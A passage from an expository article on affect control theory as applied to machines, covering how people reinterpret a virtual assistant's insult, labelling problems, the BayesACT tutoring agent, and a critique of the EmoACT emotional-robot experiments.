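The principle may also work differently for machines. Suppose that a virtual assistant insults a customer. By analogy with the nurse, the customer may expect it to apologise, decide that it was joking, or start thinking of it as a spam bot. But the customer can also conclude that the program has a bug and hasn't insulted anyone. This restores the good feeling about virtual assistants without changing the label or finding a kinder name for the act. People can sometimes explain a human's behaviour in a similar way, for instance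 by saying that a patient was delirious, but this kind of explanation is available for almost any machine. The equations can't represent an event that turns out not to be an action.

To test the principle, researchers could have people read about a virtual assistant that insults someone, then ask them to describe in their own words what happened and what the assistant will do next. They could do the same for a person with similar ratings, such as the education administrator that Shank and colleagues matched with "virtual assistant". If the principle holds for machines, people's descriptions should have lower deflection than the original sentence, and most should still describe an act. If most people mention a fault in the assistant, the theory would need an extra step before anyone could apply it to machines.

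The theory also has a known weakness in choosing labels, which could be worse for machines. Joseph and Morgan (2021), in *Friend or Foe*, point out that using ratings alone can give strange results. In a simulation by other researchers, two programs that had to work out each other's identity settled on "conservative" and "great grandmother". The feelings attached to the two labels fitted, but people expect a great grandmother to be with a great grandchild.

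Affect control theorists usually deal with this by restricting the labels to one setting. In a school, for example, they allow only teachers, pupils and other school roles. Joseph and Morgan argue that this is too crude. A doctor usually deals with patients, but people who have to guess whom a doctor would punch will choose a trespasser over a patient, because they use their feelings about punching as well as their knowledge of hospitals. In their experiments, a model that combined both kinds of information predicted people's choices better than models that used only one.

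Going by the ratings alone, people could relabel a robot whose behaviour doesn't fit its label as almost anything, even a mayor. Researchers would also need to know which labels people consider possible for a machine. They would have to allow for people who change a program's label, say from "assistant" to "chatbot", without changing their minds about what it is.

### Agents built on the theory

Some computer scientists have used the theory to design machines that act or show emotions as a person might. Hoey and colleagues built BayesACT, a program that uses the theory to choose how to treat its user. The original theory assumes that everyone's identity is known, but BayesACT assigns probabilities to a range of possible identities for its user and updates them as the user acts. It then looks for an action that serves its purpose, such as getting a student through an exam, while keeping deflection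 low.

The program separates what to do from how to do it. A tutoring program may have decided that the student needs a certain exercise, but it can present it as a command (−0.1, 1.3, 1.6) or a suggestion (1.8, 1.4, 0.8). The potency is nearly the same, but the suggestion is much nicer. Which is better depends on the student, since some respond well to a challenge and others don't. The researchers applied the program to exam practice and to prompting people with Alzheimer's disease while they wash their hands. In both cases, they assumed that people make better progress when deflection is low, which needs testing.

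Corrao, Nardelli and colleagues (2025), in *EmoACT*, used the theory to give Pepper, a humanoid robot, emotions of its own. In the theory, a person's emotion depends on the impression an event has created of them and how far that impression is from their identity. Someone who seems better than their role would suggest should feel especially good. EmoACT uses the user's face, gaze and distance to estimate what they think of the robot, then compares this with a fixed identity for the robot to work out an emotion. The robot then shows anger, fear, happiness or sadness through gestures and eye colour.

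The robot told people a detective story or a story about wizards, and they chose what should happen at certain points. Some choices were meant to reflect well or badly on the robot. For instance, it offered to talk to a stranger whose language it knew, and the user could accept or refuse. Everyone met the robot twice, once with emotions and once without. An experimenter in the room heard the answers and entered them by hand, because the robot's microphone was unreliable.

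In the first experiment, 14 people in Sweden met a robot that showed emotions only after they had made a choice. They rated the emotional version higher for agency, meaning abilities such as planning its actions, but on average rated it slightly lower for emotional experience than the version without emotions. Several called it frenetic and unnatural. In the second, 16 people in Italy met a robot that could show emotions with every new sentence. They rated the emotional version higher for both agency and emotional experience, including the capacity to feel joy and pain. In both experiments, the two versions did not differ significantly in how likeable, humanlike or intelligent they seemed.

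Corrao and colleagues conclude that the theory can give robots emotions, but the evidence is weak. They counted a difference as significant if it had a probability below 10 per cent of arising by chance, twice the usual limit, and they tested seven scales in each of two experiments. With 14 tests, one or two would typically pass by chance, and three passed.

The robot's emotions also follow the theory only loosely. Robinson and colleagues explain that the pleasantness of an emotion should be roughly twice the evaluation of the impression, minus the evaluation of the identity. Someone who lives up to a very good identity should therefore feel very good, and someone who lives up to a poor one should feel bad. EmoACT instead subtracts the identity's evaluation from the impression's and adds one, so a robot that exactly lives up to its identity is given a mildly pleasant emotion, whatever the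 identity is.

The paper also lists anger with an evaluation of 1.95, on the pleasant side of the scale and close to the profile for happiness. If that is not a misprint, the robot may sometimes have shown anger when it should have looked pleased. People might not have noticed, since many who watched videos of its angry gestures beforehand mistook them for happy ones.

Even a clear result would have shown only that people notice when a robot gestures and changes the colour of its eyes. To test whether the emotions chosen using affect control theory were the right ones, the researchers would have needed a third version of the robot that showed the same emotions just as often but at random moments.
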